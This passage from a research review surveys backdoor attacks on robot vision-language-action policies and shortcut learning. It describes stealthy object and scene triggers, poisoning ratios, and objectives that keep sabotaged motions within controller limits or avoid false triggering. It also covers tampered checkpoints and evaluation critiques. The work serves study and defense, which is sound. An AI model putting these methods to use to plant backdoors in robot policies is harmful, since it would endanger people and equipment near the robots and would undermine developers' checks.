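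A cosine of −0.4 explains the drowning out but not the collapse. Suppose that $g_c$ is $k$ times as long as $g_b$ and that each small training step follows their sum. Each step then lowers the backdoor penalty in proportion to $1-0.4k$ and the clean penalty in proportion to $1-0.4/k$. Once $k$ exceeds 2.5, the backdoor gets worse with each step while the clean tasks keep improving. The clean tasks would get worse only if the poisoned gradient were more than 2.5 times as long as the clean one, in which case the clean gradient would be the one drowned out.

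The experiments produced both outcomes:

| Experiment | Actions paired with the trigger | Poisoned share | Clean success | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, poisoning baseline | Random | Not stated | 0% | No goal set |
| Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA | A recorded task | 10% | 79.6% | 58.4% |
| Li and colleagues, OpenVLA, object trigger only | A recorded task | 4% | 91.8% | 50.4% |
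| Chen and colleagues, patch baseline, LIBERO-Spatial | Attacker's target action | 5% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, visible trigger alone, LIBERO-Long | Attacker's target action | 5% | 88.1% | 3.2% |

The last two rows come from the same paper. In the final row, Chen and colleagues removed one component of their attack, which left an ordinary visible trigger. The backdoor barely worked, but the policy performed well without the trigger. This is the result we would expect from interference, and it makes interference a poor explanation for the collapse in the row above. Chen and colleagues cite the collapsed models' high training error as proof that their implementation was correct, but an implementation mistake could also cause high training error.

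Li and colleagues used ordinary training on mixed data, and their 50.4% is an average of very uneven results. With a popcorn container as the only trigger, their attack succeeded in 98.9% of triggered rollouts on LIBERO-Object and 5.3% on LIBERO-Goal, with clean success above 94% in both. So simple poisoning can fail without harming the policy. *TrapVLA* (2026), which studies triggers in the wording of the instruction, found that adding poisoned data did not reliably strengthen a weak attack, and that how the examples were spread over the course of the movement also mattered.

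The conflict between the papers is therefore mostly about definitions. Poisoning works when the demonstrations show a consistent behavior that the policy can learn. Interference makes a backdoor harder to learn, especially with few demonstrations, but it does not explain cases where the robot can no longer do anything.

Chen and colleagues address this by adding a faint pattern to the poisoned images so that the two gradients become roughly unrelated. This method reached the attacker's goal in 83.5% of triggered rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial, with 88.8% clean success, and required no control over training. A second version, for attackers who can edit the weights, confines the backdoor to neurons that normal tasks barely use. It reached the attacker's goal in only 72.5% of triggered rollouts, so greater access did not improve the result here.

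### Triggers that suit the scene

A pixel block or a bright red stick might attract attention, so An and colleagues used two kinds of trigger meant to raise no suspicion. One is the state of an ordinary object, such as a cup turned upside down or a drawer left open. The other is something in the background, such as a potted plant or a person wearing a watch.

An and colleagues attacked $\pi_0$, which turns noise into a movement over a series of steps. The early steps set the general direction, and the later ones refine it. The researchers changed the training objective so that the early steps point slightly in the wrong direction when the trigger is in view. The error grows as the movement takes shape, but the later steps still make the movement smooth. They also trained the network to keep its outputs at their normal strength. In a test without this addition, the arm moved jerkily, at roughly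 three times its usual top speed, which a simple speed check would catch.

In the subtler of their two versions, the arm narrowly misses and the gripper closes on empty air. As with BadVLA, the aim is only to make the robot fail. The table shows failure rates for this version and for BadVLA, which An and colleagues adapted to $\pi_0$. The second column shows how often the untouched model failed without a trigger.

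| Suite | Untouched $\pi_0$ | Object state: FlowHijack | Object state: BadVLA | Background: FlowHijack | Background: BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 14.8% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| Goal | 4.2% | 100% | 11.2% | 100% | 11.7% |
| Object | 1.2% | 73.1% | 68.9% | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| Spatial | 3.2% | 91.1% | 13.4% | 100% | 15.3% |

Clean success stayed within 3.4 percentage points of the untouched model's. An and colleagues suggest that BadVLA fails with such triggers because a good vision model gives an upright cup and an inverted one nearly the same features, so pushing those features apart works against its earlier training. That may be true for Goal and Spatial, but it doesn't explain why BadVLA did roughly as well as the other attack in three of the four comparisons on Long and Object. The adapted BadVLA also lacked the part of the original objective that ties clean features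 to a reference copy, so the comparison may understate how well the original attack works.

The inverted cup is a very selective trigger. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot failed every time the cup was upside down, but only about 10% of the time when it stood upright or lay on its side. A tester who put the same cup on the table upright would see almost nothing unusual. The trigger also worked at half and twice its original size, whereas Zhou and colleagues' packet of cookies mostly had to match the size in the training data.

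An and colleagues still poisoned 10% of the demonstrations, the same share as in GoBA's main experiments. They show a white bag in the background and a covered cup each causing a real arm to miss its grasp, but they report no success rates for that arm.

### A whole task from five recordings

Huang and colleagues had the harder aim of making the robot carry out a complete task of the attacker's choosing when only 1% of the demonstrations, or five per suite, were poisoned. They first kept the policy fixed and adjusted the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position until the model's attention and predicted actions shifted toward it. They then trained the policy so that clean and poisoned demonstrations changed separate sets of added weights, which limits interference, and merged all the weights into one ordinary-looking model.

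Across four models and four suites, the robot picked up the trigger object and left it at the attacker's chosen destination in 78.2% of triggered rollouts. The strongest earlier attack reached 15.5% with the same share of poisoned data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' success rate averaged 3.8 percentage points below published figures for unpoisoned models. On a real robot arm, with two poisoned demonstrations per task alongside 200 clean ones, the attack succeeded in 46 of 80 attempts.

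The attack needs only 1% of the recordings, but the attacker also knows the model's weights, designs the object to suit them and controls the optimization. A dataset contributor with five recordings could not do the same.

The comparison with earlier attacks is also uneven. On OpenVLA-OFT, Huang and colleagues started their attack from a policy that had already learned the clean tasks, but started the older attacks from the general OpenVLA weights. This could account for some of the gap.

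Tests of the separate parts, on OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-Spatial, are more informative:

| Trigger object | Training | Clean success | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Separated | 95.2% | 20.4% |
| Optimized | Shared | 89.2% | 68.8% |
| Optimized | Separated | 95.2% | 86.4% |

Most of the gain came from optimizing the object. Separating the updates also helped, which is further evidence of interference, but shared training did not ruin the policy or prevent the backdoor. An attacker must know the model's weights to optimize the object, but doesn't need to control training. Someone who knew which open model a developer planned to use might therefore get much of the benefit just by contributing recordings, although Huang and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

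### Nothing to find in the user's data

Controlling the training has so far let attackers use either fewer poisoned demonstrations or more natural triggers, but not both in the same experiment. Huang and colleagues needed only five poisoned recordings per suite, but their trigger was a specially patterned object. An and colleagues used everyday scenes as triggers, but with ten times the share of poisoned data.

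An attacker who distributes a tampered checkpoint instead of a poisoned dataset never exposes the poisoned material to the user. A company that downloads the model and trains it further on its own demonstrations can check every one and find nothing wrong, because the backdoor was already in the weights. With *BadVLA*, even the publisher's demonstrations would pass inspection, because the second phase uses only clean ones and the triggered images from the first phase have no actions attached. The user has to look for the backdoor in the weights or in the robot's behavior.

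## Do object triggers work on real robots?

Object triggers work on real robots, but much less predictably than in simulation. Most of the attacks described so far ran in LIBERO, where the lighting never changes and every copy of an object looks identical. On real robots, attack success rates range from under 20% to 100% (ten out of ten), depending on the object, the policy and what the attacker wants the robot to do.

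### What a real object must survive

An attacker who edits a trigger into the camera image can give the policy the same pixels in the same place every time. A physical object looks different from different positions, and many robots have a camera on the wrist, so the object's appearance changes as the arm moves.

Flat markings suffer most from this. A marking of area $A$, seen from a distance $d$ and at an angle $\phi$ away from head-on, covers an area of the image roughly proportional to

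$$\frac{A\cos\phi}{d^2}$$

At 75° it appears about a quarter as large as it does head-on, and doubling the distance divides that by four again.

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of viewing angle using adversarial objects rather than backdoors, but the geometry is the same. In simulation, a gripper with a wrist camera had to reach a can of tomato soup while a specially patterned mustard bottle stood nearby. The bottle drew the gripper in 78% of attempts when seen within 10° of head-on, and a flat patch with a pattern optimized in the same way did so in 73%. Beyond 70°, the bottle worked in 34% of attempts and the patch in 11%.

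Lee and colleagues then printed their patterns on real objects and tested them on a Fetch robot. In one of two test scenes, a cube drew the gripper in 60% of attempts and a cylinder in 73%. The rate was between 50% and 57% under steady dim or bright light, 37% when a monitor cast changing light on the scene, and 43% when 40–70% of the object was hidden.

The robot's arm can block the camera's view of a trigger, especially one attached to the gripper or to the object the robot is handling. If the robot has several cameras, a trigger visible to one may be out of view of another, whereas an attacker who edits images can put the trigger into every view. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing this multi-camera problem when they tried a pattern optimized for a single wrist camera on a stereo pair in simulation. The pattern drew the gripper in 63% of attempts, compared with 79% for the original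 camera.

### Three tests on robot arms

The best physical results come from *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In one task, the arm sorted gray and black screws into separate containers. In the other, it moved items from a table to a tray and placed them by color. The researchers altered five demonstrations, or 10% of the total, so that the arm dropped a black screw or some blue solder wire while lifting it. In those demonstrations, an ordinary workplace object lay near the edge of the scene. They then trained an action-chunking policy on all the demonstrations in the usual way.

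| Arm | Task | Clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC | Sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC | Boxing | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm 6 | Sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm 6 | Boxing | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The altered movements had to stay within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and force, because an industrial controller may cut short or stop any movement that exceeds them. A safety system that checks only those limits would therefore not prevent the drop.

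The placement of the object favored the attacker. It lay away from the work, in view of a camera looking down from above, so the arm was unlikely to cover it. Zhang and colleagues note that a trigger on a task object or on the arm would often disappear from view during the movement, which could make the attack less reliable. They report no trials with the object moved, turned or differently lit, and they call their study preliminary. (Researchers testing a defense in *When Attention Betrays* (2026) did vary the trigger's position, placing it at random points in the camera's view.)

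In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues tried a harder task on a Franka arm. Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, is triggered by an object and a phrase together, here a blue cube on the table and the word "magic" between asterisks in the instruction. They trained two backdoored policies based on $\pi_0$-fast, a version of $\pi_0$ that predicts tokens, with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. When both cues were present, one policy was meant to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish can and the other to put it on a plate. On average, the policies carried out the attacker's task in 50% of triggered trials and completed the normal task in 60% of clean trials.

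BackdoorVLA seems to have worked at least as well on the real arm as it did in simulation with $\pi_0$-fast, where it averaged 48.2%, although the tasks were different. Li and colleagues describe their real-world results as lower than the simulated ones, but for BackdoorVLA this is true only in comparison with its simulated average over three models, 58.4%.

The experiment can't show whether the cube contributed anything, because the cube and the phrase always appeared together. In simulation, averaged over the three models, the phrase alone reached the attacker's goal in 66.7% of triggered rollouts, both together in 58.4% and the object alone in 46.2%. The phrase may therefore have caused most of the effect on the real arm too.

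Li and colleagues ran a separate, more direct test of objects on the same arm, rebuilding DropVLA with a blue cube as its only trigger. The cube had the 20% success rate reported earlier, compared with 94% for a red dot edited into the image with the same model in simulation. Zhang and colleagues got a similar dropping behavior to work in 36 of 40 rollouts. They used more than twice the share of poisoned demonstrations, a different policy and a trigger placed well out of the way, but neither group tested which of these differences mattered.

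Object triggers have been tested on physical robot arms since at least 2024, when Wang, Pan and colleagues published *Robot Collapse* (since revised). Their attack, TrojanRobot, targets an older kind of system made of separate parts. A language model breaks the instruction into steps, a vision-language model finds the named objects in the camera image, and ready-made routines move the arm. The attacker supplies an extra component that sits between the language model and the vision-language model. It normally passes on the object names unchanged, but when it detects the trigger, it swaps or replaces them, and the arm handles the wrong object.

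Wang and colleagues tested object triggers on a UR3e arm with 18 everyday tasks, three runs and four vision models. They first trained a small model to recognize a yellow CD, and the attack achieved the attacker's aim in only 17% of triggered attempts. They then replaced the small model with a large vision-language model, which needed no training and had hidden instructions describing the trigger object. The average success rate with this version was between 35% and 56%, depending on the attacker's aim. Rates for individual vision models ranged from 0% to 83%. The same attacks averaged 86–90% in simulation.

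The small model's success depended heavily on the camera. It gave the attacker's output for 42% of triggered photographs taken within 15° of head-on, 25% of those taken at 45–60°, and none at 60–75°. Its success rate was highest, at 38%, on photographs from a phone like the one used to collect its training images, and fell to 32% and 22% with two cameras made for robot arms. This system only has to recognize its trigger before choosing an object, whereas a backdoor in a visuomotor policy has to keep working while the arm moves.

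### A patch on the floor

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attacks a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. Its policy was trained entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward for good behavior. The policy takes in a camera image and distance readings from a laser scanner. A printed patch on the floor changes the image but not the readings, so the policy's combined input is never exactly the same twice when the trigger appears.

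During training, the researchers pasted patches into the images at 5% of the steps, choosing the steps with the most influence on learning, and trained the policy to turn, drive straight or stop when a patch was in view. They then printed a patch and laid it on the real robot's route. The robot did what the attacker wanted in 83.5% of triggered trials with one standard learning algorithm and 76.3% with another. Without the patch, it reached its goal about 89% and 91% of the time, respectively, which is two to three percentage points below policies without the backdoor. The paper does not give the number of trials.

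The attack depended on varying the patch during training. A generator produced a new pattern for each use, and the researchers varied the patch's size, brightness and contrast and sometimes covered part of it. With one fixed pattern, the success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. With generated patterns but none of the other variations, it was 56.7%. Huang, Ye and colleagues argue that varied patterns help the policy handle the changing laser readings. The experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that training on many patterns makes a policy more tolerant of a badly lit or distorted print.

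The paper describes an attacker who can only alter some of the training data, but its procedure also adds its own updates to the policy, so in practice the attacker needs control of training.

### Teaching an agent when the object is there

A household robot that moves from room to room sees the same object from different distances and angles, and against different backgrounds. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in simulation, using agents built on vision-language models. Each agent sees the scene from its own position and chooses its next action in words, such as picking up a particular object, and the simulator handles the movements. The two triggers were a knife, which the agent was meant to put on the sofa, and a vase, which it was meant to drop on the floor.

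After ordinary training on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples, the agent sometimes started on the attacker's plan when no trigger was present, and in the worst case it did so in 81.3% of trigger-free scenes. A backdoor like this would be useless to an attacker, since anybody testing the agent would notice it.

Zhan and colleagues fixed this with contrastive training. They built pairs of examples with the same instruction and the same history of actions, one with the object in view and one without it. To make the second half of a pair, they removed the object from the scene and replayed the agent's actions up to that point. Training then uses a penalty whose main term is

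$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{+}\mid h,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{+}\mid h,v)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{-}\mid h,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{-}\mid h,v)}\right)$$

$h$ is the history, $v$ is the current image, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The penalty falls as the model shifts probability from the unwanted action $a^{-}$ to the preferred action $a^{+}$. The attacker's action is preferred when the object is in view, and the normal action is preferred otherwise. The two halves of a pair are the same in every other way, so the model can get both right only if its action depends on whether the object is present.

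The table shows results on two simulated benchmarks before and after contrastive training. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's switches to the attacker's plan that were correct and the share of the switches it should have made that it did make. A perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark and model | False triggering | F1 score | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGibson (knife), Qwen2-VL | 7.0% → 0% | 0.713 → 0.923 | 47.6% → 77.9% | 10% → 18% |
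| OmniGibson (knife), InternVL3 | 50.0% → 0% | 0.562 → 0.951 | 46.5% → 74.1% | 11% → 23% |
| ALFRED (vase), Qwen2-VL | 22.5% → 0% | 0.667 → 0.721 | 40.2% → 59.2% | 17% → 34% |
| ALFRED (vase), InternVL3 | 81.3% → 0% | 0.655 → 0.872 | 69.0% → 80.8% | 16% → 26% |

Each benchmark had 100 test scenarios with the object and 100 without. Contrastive training eliminated false triggering in all four cases. The agents remained poor at their ordinary tasks but were much better at the attacker's task, probably because it was always the same.

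The backdoor still activated 92.3% of the time when the knife lay in a bathroom, garden, garage, hallway or supermarket, although in training it had appeared only in realistic places, such as on kitchen and living room tables. Most of the failures on ALFRED happened because the backdoor never activated, in part because the vase was small in the image or partially hidden. Changing the background therefore weakened this attack less than making the object hard to see. Nobody has yet shown the same precision on a physical robot.

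### Did the backdoor cause the failure?

A robot that fails when an unfamiliar object is on the table may not have a backdoor. Policies learn from a limited set of scenes, so anything new can disrupt them. In tests by Lee and colleagues on the Fetch robot, untampered policies failed to reach their target in 60–77% of trials with an adversarial object present, and went to that object instead in 50–73%.

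The way to find out is to show the same object, in the same places, to a clean policy trained in the same way. This gives four success rates: the backdoored policy without and with the object, $S^{\text{bd}}_{0}$ and $S^{\text{bd}}_{\text{obj}}$, and the clean policy without and with it, $S^{\text{cl}}_{0}$ and $S^{\text{cl}}_{\text{obj}}$. The part of the damage that the backdoor accounts for is then roughly

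$$\big(S^{\text{bd}}_{0}-S^{\text{bd}}_{\text{obj}}\big)-\big(S^{\text{cl}}_{0}-S^{\text{cl}}_{\text{obj}}\big)$$

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) ran this control in simulation. They attacked world models, which are learned simulators that predict the result of each action. A separate controller uses these predictions to choose actions. The trigger was a red patch added to the image, and they did not test a printed version. The table gives performance without and with the patch, as total reward for the first two tasks and success rate for the others.

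| Task | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 940 → 940 | 961 → 42 |
| Cheetah run | 887 → 875 | 861 → 1 |
| PushT | 96% → 94% | 82% → 1% |
| TwoRoom | 87% → 87% | 87% → 29% |
| Cube | 68% → 60% | 67% → 25% |
| Reacher | 81% → 52% | 78% → 11% |

For the two-legged walker and the running cheetah, the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the drop in performance. In Reacher, where a simple arm has to reach a target, the patch alone lowered the clean model's performance by 29 percentage points. The poisoned model's performance fell by 67 points, so the backdoor accounts for about 38 of them. Without the clean model as a control, a study would have overstated the backdoor's effect by three quarters. The comparison is imperfect because the clean models had an extra round of training on clean data.

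Riaño and colleagues also measured how closely the controller's actions matched the attacker's chosen direction when it failed, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In Reacher, with the patch in view, the poisoned model scored 0.95 and the clean model scored about 0. The patch could disturb the clean model but couldn't make it act as the attacker intended.

Lee and colleagues found similar evidence in simulation. When they optimized the mustard bottle's pattern only to disrupt the policy, not to draw the gripper in, the policy missed its target in 15.2% of attempts but went to the bottle in 0.04%. A robot that carries out a specific, unlikely plan is therefore much better evidence of a backdoor than one that fails in some other way.

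None of the four groups who tested object or patch backdoors on the robots above reports the control, a test of a clean policy with the trigger present. Zhang and colleagues took all their measurements on the backdoored policy. Huang, Ye and colleagues tested a clean policy without the patch, but left its attack column blank. Wang and colleagues give the clean system's success rate only for scenes without a trigger, and Li and colleagues report no trials of an untampered policy with the blue cube. *BadVLA* does include the control in its formula, but its results are from simulation.

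The missing control matters more for some results than for others. It would probably change little for BackdoorVLA, because an untampered policy is unlikely to put fried chicken on a plate when told to do something else. Any robot might drop a screw by mistake, but hardly at the right moment nine times out of ten. The floor patch is harder to judge, because a navigating robot turns, stops and drives straight on anyway. TrojanRobot's highest average, 56%, was for an attack that stops the arm from getting anything done, and the untouched system already failed 41% of its tasks.

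In Li and colleagues' real-robot test of an adversarial patch, the robot failed its task in 42.5% of trials, and they count each failure as a success for the patch. But their backdoored policies failed 40% of their trials on the same arm with no trigger present. Without the clean policy's failure rate when no patch is present, we can't tell whether the patch had any effect.

### What ten rollouts can show

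Ten successes in ten rollouts do not mean that an attack always works. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of ten straight successes is $p^{10}$. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore extends down to the value at which this chance is 2.5%:

$$p=0.025^{1/10}\approx 0.69$$

The xArm result is thus compatible with an attack that fails almost a third of the time. The lowest attack success rate in Zhang and colleagues' table, 8 of 10, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so we can't tell from this experiment which arm or task is more vulnerable. Pooling all 40 triggered rollouts gives a success rate of 90%, with an interval from about 76% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the backdoor does not harm normal performance, but success in 8 of 10 clean rollouts on the FANUC sorting task leaves room for a serious loss, and they give no success rate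 for an unpoisoned policy to compare it with.

Larger studies narrow the range of plausible success rates only slowly. Huang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 46 of 80 triggered trials on a real arm, which is compatible with a true rate between about 46% and 68%. The robot failed its instructed task in 72 of those 80 trials, but also in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger. Li and colleagues say that they ran all their real-world evaluations over 200 trials, which could mean 200 for each attack or 200 altogether. BackdoorVLA's 50% success rate has an interval of about 43% to 57% if it came from 200 trials, or about 34% to 66% if each result came from 40.

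A few rollouts are enough to show a large effect if there is a control. If a clean policy dropped the screw in none of ten rollouts with the object in view, and the backdoored policy dropped it in nine of ten, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 8,000 experiments. Ten more rollouts per task and arm would have shown whether the backdoor caused the failures on the industrial arms.

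However, testing one trained policy can't show how well the attack works in general, no matter how many rollouts the test includes. The intervals above account only for chance variation between rollouts, not for a different room, object or training run. For example, policies learned DropVLA's word trigger in some training runs but not in others, so even a long test of one policy would have given a precise estimate that was wrong for some of the others.

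## Can a policy learn such a cue without an attacker?

A policy can learn such a cue from a coincidence in ordinary training data. In simulation, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025, *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*) told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel. All three reached for a can of Coke instead. The spoon and Coke tasks come from separately collected parts of the training data, and the policies seem to have chosen the task from the scene's appearance instead of the instruction, which researchers call shortcut learning.

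### When a cue predicts the action

In imitation learning, this worry goes back to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes a car that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can match the driver almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but on the road the light only comes on after the car brakes, so the policy has no cue to start braking. Covering the dashboard would improve the policy's driving, even though it would have less information.

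De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Pong by printing the player's previous action in the corner of each image. A policy trained on these images predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained without the printed actions, but scored worse when it played. They also cite another group's driving experiment, in which a policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal such a shortcut, because the recordings contain the same correlation.

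Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write the ideal as a conditional independence:

$$P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u)$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action, $u$ is the set of features that matter to the task, and $v$ is the cue. Given $u$, $a$ should not depend on $v$.

Take an invented example with 100 demonstrations of two tasks, in which somebody often left a coffee cup beside the cabinet:

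| Instruction | Cup in view | No cup |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 48 | 2 |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 2 | 48 |

The operator always did what the instruction said, so these demonstrations satisfy the equation. But a policy that chooses only by whether the cup is present also picks the right task in 96 of the 100 demonstrations. Its average penalty, calculated as before, is $-0.96\ln 0.96-0.04\ln 0.04\approx 0.17$, while a policy that follows the instruction has a penalty of zero. The two rules give different answers in only four demonstrations. If the cup had been present in all 50 drawer demonstrations and in none of the others, both rules would fit perfectly, and minimizing the penalty would not favor the instruction.

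*APT* (2026) generalizes this. If an image leaves at most $\varepsilon$ of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a penalty at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the best policy that uses it. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.17. The paper argues that training then tends to settle on the vision-only rule because it is simpler. That step is plausible but doesn't follow from the bound.

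### Why pooled robot data is full of coincidences

Xing and colleagues looked for the source of these shortcuts in 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a selection that several well-known policies have used. They turned the first image of each demonstration into a feature vector and measured the diversity of each dataset as

$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}\big]}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors of two randomly chosen images and $t$ sets how close they must be to count as similar. A dataset of identical images scores 1, and the score rises as the images spread out.

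The robot datasets all scored far below ordinary image collections on diversity. Even DROID, whose makers set out to improve diversity, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The datasets also shared few tasks, with only 165 of 182,158 appearing in more than one dataset. Some datasets contained coincidental correlations. In one from Berkeley, people moved about in the background during recording, and the background changed at about the same times as the task.

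To show how this produces shortcuts, Xing and colleagues consider two datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each, task and viewpoint are independent. They measure how strongly the two are linked in the pooled data by normalized mutual information, which is 0 for no link and 1 for a perfect one, and prove that it equals

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints in each dataset. If each laboratory records one task from one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the viewpoint identifies the task completely. If each records four tasks from four viewpoints in equal numbers, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to a third. The viewpoint still gives away the laboratory, but no longer the exact task.

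A further result in the same paper puts an upper limit on the link when the datasets overlap, and this limit reaches zero once they share every task and viewpoint. That is too optimistic, because the laboratories would also have to record the shared tasks and viewpoints in similar proportions. For example, two laboratories might both record tasks A and B from the left and the right, but one chooses A 90% of the time and the left 90% of the time, while the other favors B and the right just as strongly. Their datasets overlap completely, yet 82% of the pooled recordings from the left show task A.

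### Breaking the coincidence in the data

Xing and colleagues tested the theory on LIBERO-Spatial. They trained policies on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, then tested them with the angles swapped. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies went to the position paired with the camera angle in training and never completed the instructed task. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together made all three models tested rely less on the camera angle, including $\pi_0$, which had already trained on a large amount of robot data. The policies stopped following the camera angle before they learned to do the task properly.

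More variety helps only if it is independent of the task, and otherwise it can make a policy perform worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own, MiniVLA, a small VLA model, dropped to zero success in the swapped tests.

They then trained $\pi_0$ on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right. Human reviewers scored each swapped trial from 0 (the robot tried to follow the instruction) to 1 (it clearly followed the camera angle).

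| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked as a bridge, even though nobody recorded the missing combinations of bag and camera. In another test on the arm, digitally swapping objects between two scenes lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. Each condition had only ten trials, but the changes are large. The study shows that the structure of the data can cause shortcuts, but Xing and colleagues did not identify which cues policies pick up from Open X-Embodiment.

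Tong and colleagues went further with generated data. Their software repaints a demonstration video with a new background or new lighting while keeping the outlines and the robot's movements. They trained policies on equal amounts of real and generated video and compared them with policies trained on the real video alone, with 20 trials per result:

| Policy and task | Familiar scene | New lighting | Extra objects | New background | New table texture |
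|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, picking up a toy | 40% → 70% | 35% → 70% | 30% → 65% | 5% → 85% | 5% → 85% |
| $\pi_0$, folding clothes | 60% → 80% | 50% → 80% | 45% → 75% | 10% → 85% | 10% → 85% |
| Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy | 55% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 85% | 0% → 85% |

The gains are striking, but they don't show the paper's main claim, that the mixing ratio mattered. Tong and colleagues choose the ratio with a score computed from image features before training, and the robot tests include no other ratio. In offline tests of predicted movements, the score predicted performance poorly. It was lower for four parts generated video to one part real than for real video alone, yet the four-to-one policy performed far better in unfamiliar scenes.

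### Changing the policy instead of the data

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, leave both the data and the weights alone. At each step, their software erases the object named in the instruction from the camera image and fills in the gap. The policy then predicts an action twice, from the original image $o$ and from the edited image $\hat o$, and the software combines the two predictions:

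$$\pi^{*}(a\mid \ell,o)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid \ell,o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid \ell,o)}{\pi(a\mid \ell,\hat o)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. An action that stays likely without the target object probably depends on something else, so the formula makes it less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy gives a wrong action a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, and that erasing the target changes these to 80% and 20%. With $\alpha=1$, the formula raises the right action's probability from 40% to 64%.

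Across nine simulated tasks, this raised average success from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA and from 63.9% to 69.6% for $\pi_0$. On six real tasks, it more than doubled $\pi_0$'s average success rate (a relative gain of 108%), but tasks took 24% longer to complete. Some gains started from a very low success rate, such as stacking cubes, which rose from 5% to 10%, or from one success in 20 trials to two.

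*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called task scrubbing, which adds a small classifier trained to predict the task from the visual tokens alone. The training procedure updates the classifier as usual but reverses its gradient before passing it to the vision part of the policy. This keeps changing the vision part in ways that make the classifier fail, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the visual tokens.

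The researchers trained each policy on two tasks, each paired with its own visual cue, and tested it with the cues swapped. The table shows results without and with scrubbing.

| Cue | Model | Followed the cue | Did the instructed task | Success with the original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (LIBERO) | $\pi_0$ | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| Camera angle (LIBERO) | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
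| Camera angle (LIBERO) | SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| Background (simulated) | $\pi_0$ | 100% → 0% | 0% → 62% | 94% → 85% |
| Cup color and background (real arm) | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 97.5% |

Scrubbing worked in two of the three training runs averaged for $\pi_{0.5}$, but in the third the policy still followed the cue about 90% of the time. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never followed the camera angle even without scrubbing, so the training data alone doesn't determine whether a policy learns a shortcut.

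Scrubbing left the cue in the network, but the policy no longer relied on it. After training, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength separately for each model using results from the swapped tests, and someone who doesn't know the cue can't run those tests. The experiments also covered only two tasks at a time.

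Making a policy rely more on the instruction may strengthen the opposite shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes this shortcut, in which the arm responds to the instruction with a familiar movement and reaches for where the object used to be. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several kinds of causal confusion and finds that each has needed its own remedy. The exception is asking an expert for corrections while the policy runs, which is expensive.

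### How a planted trigger differs

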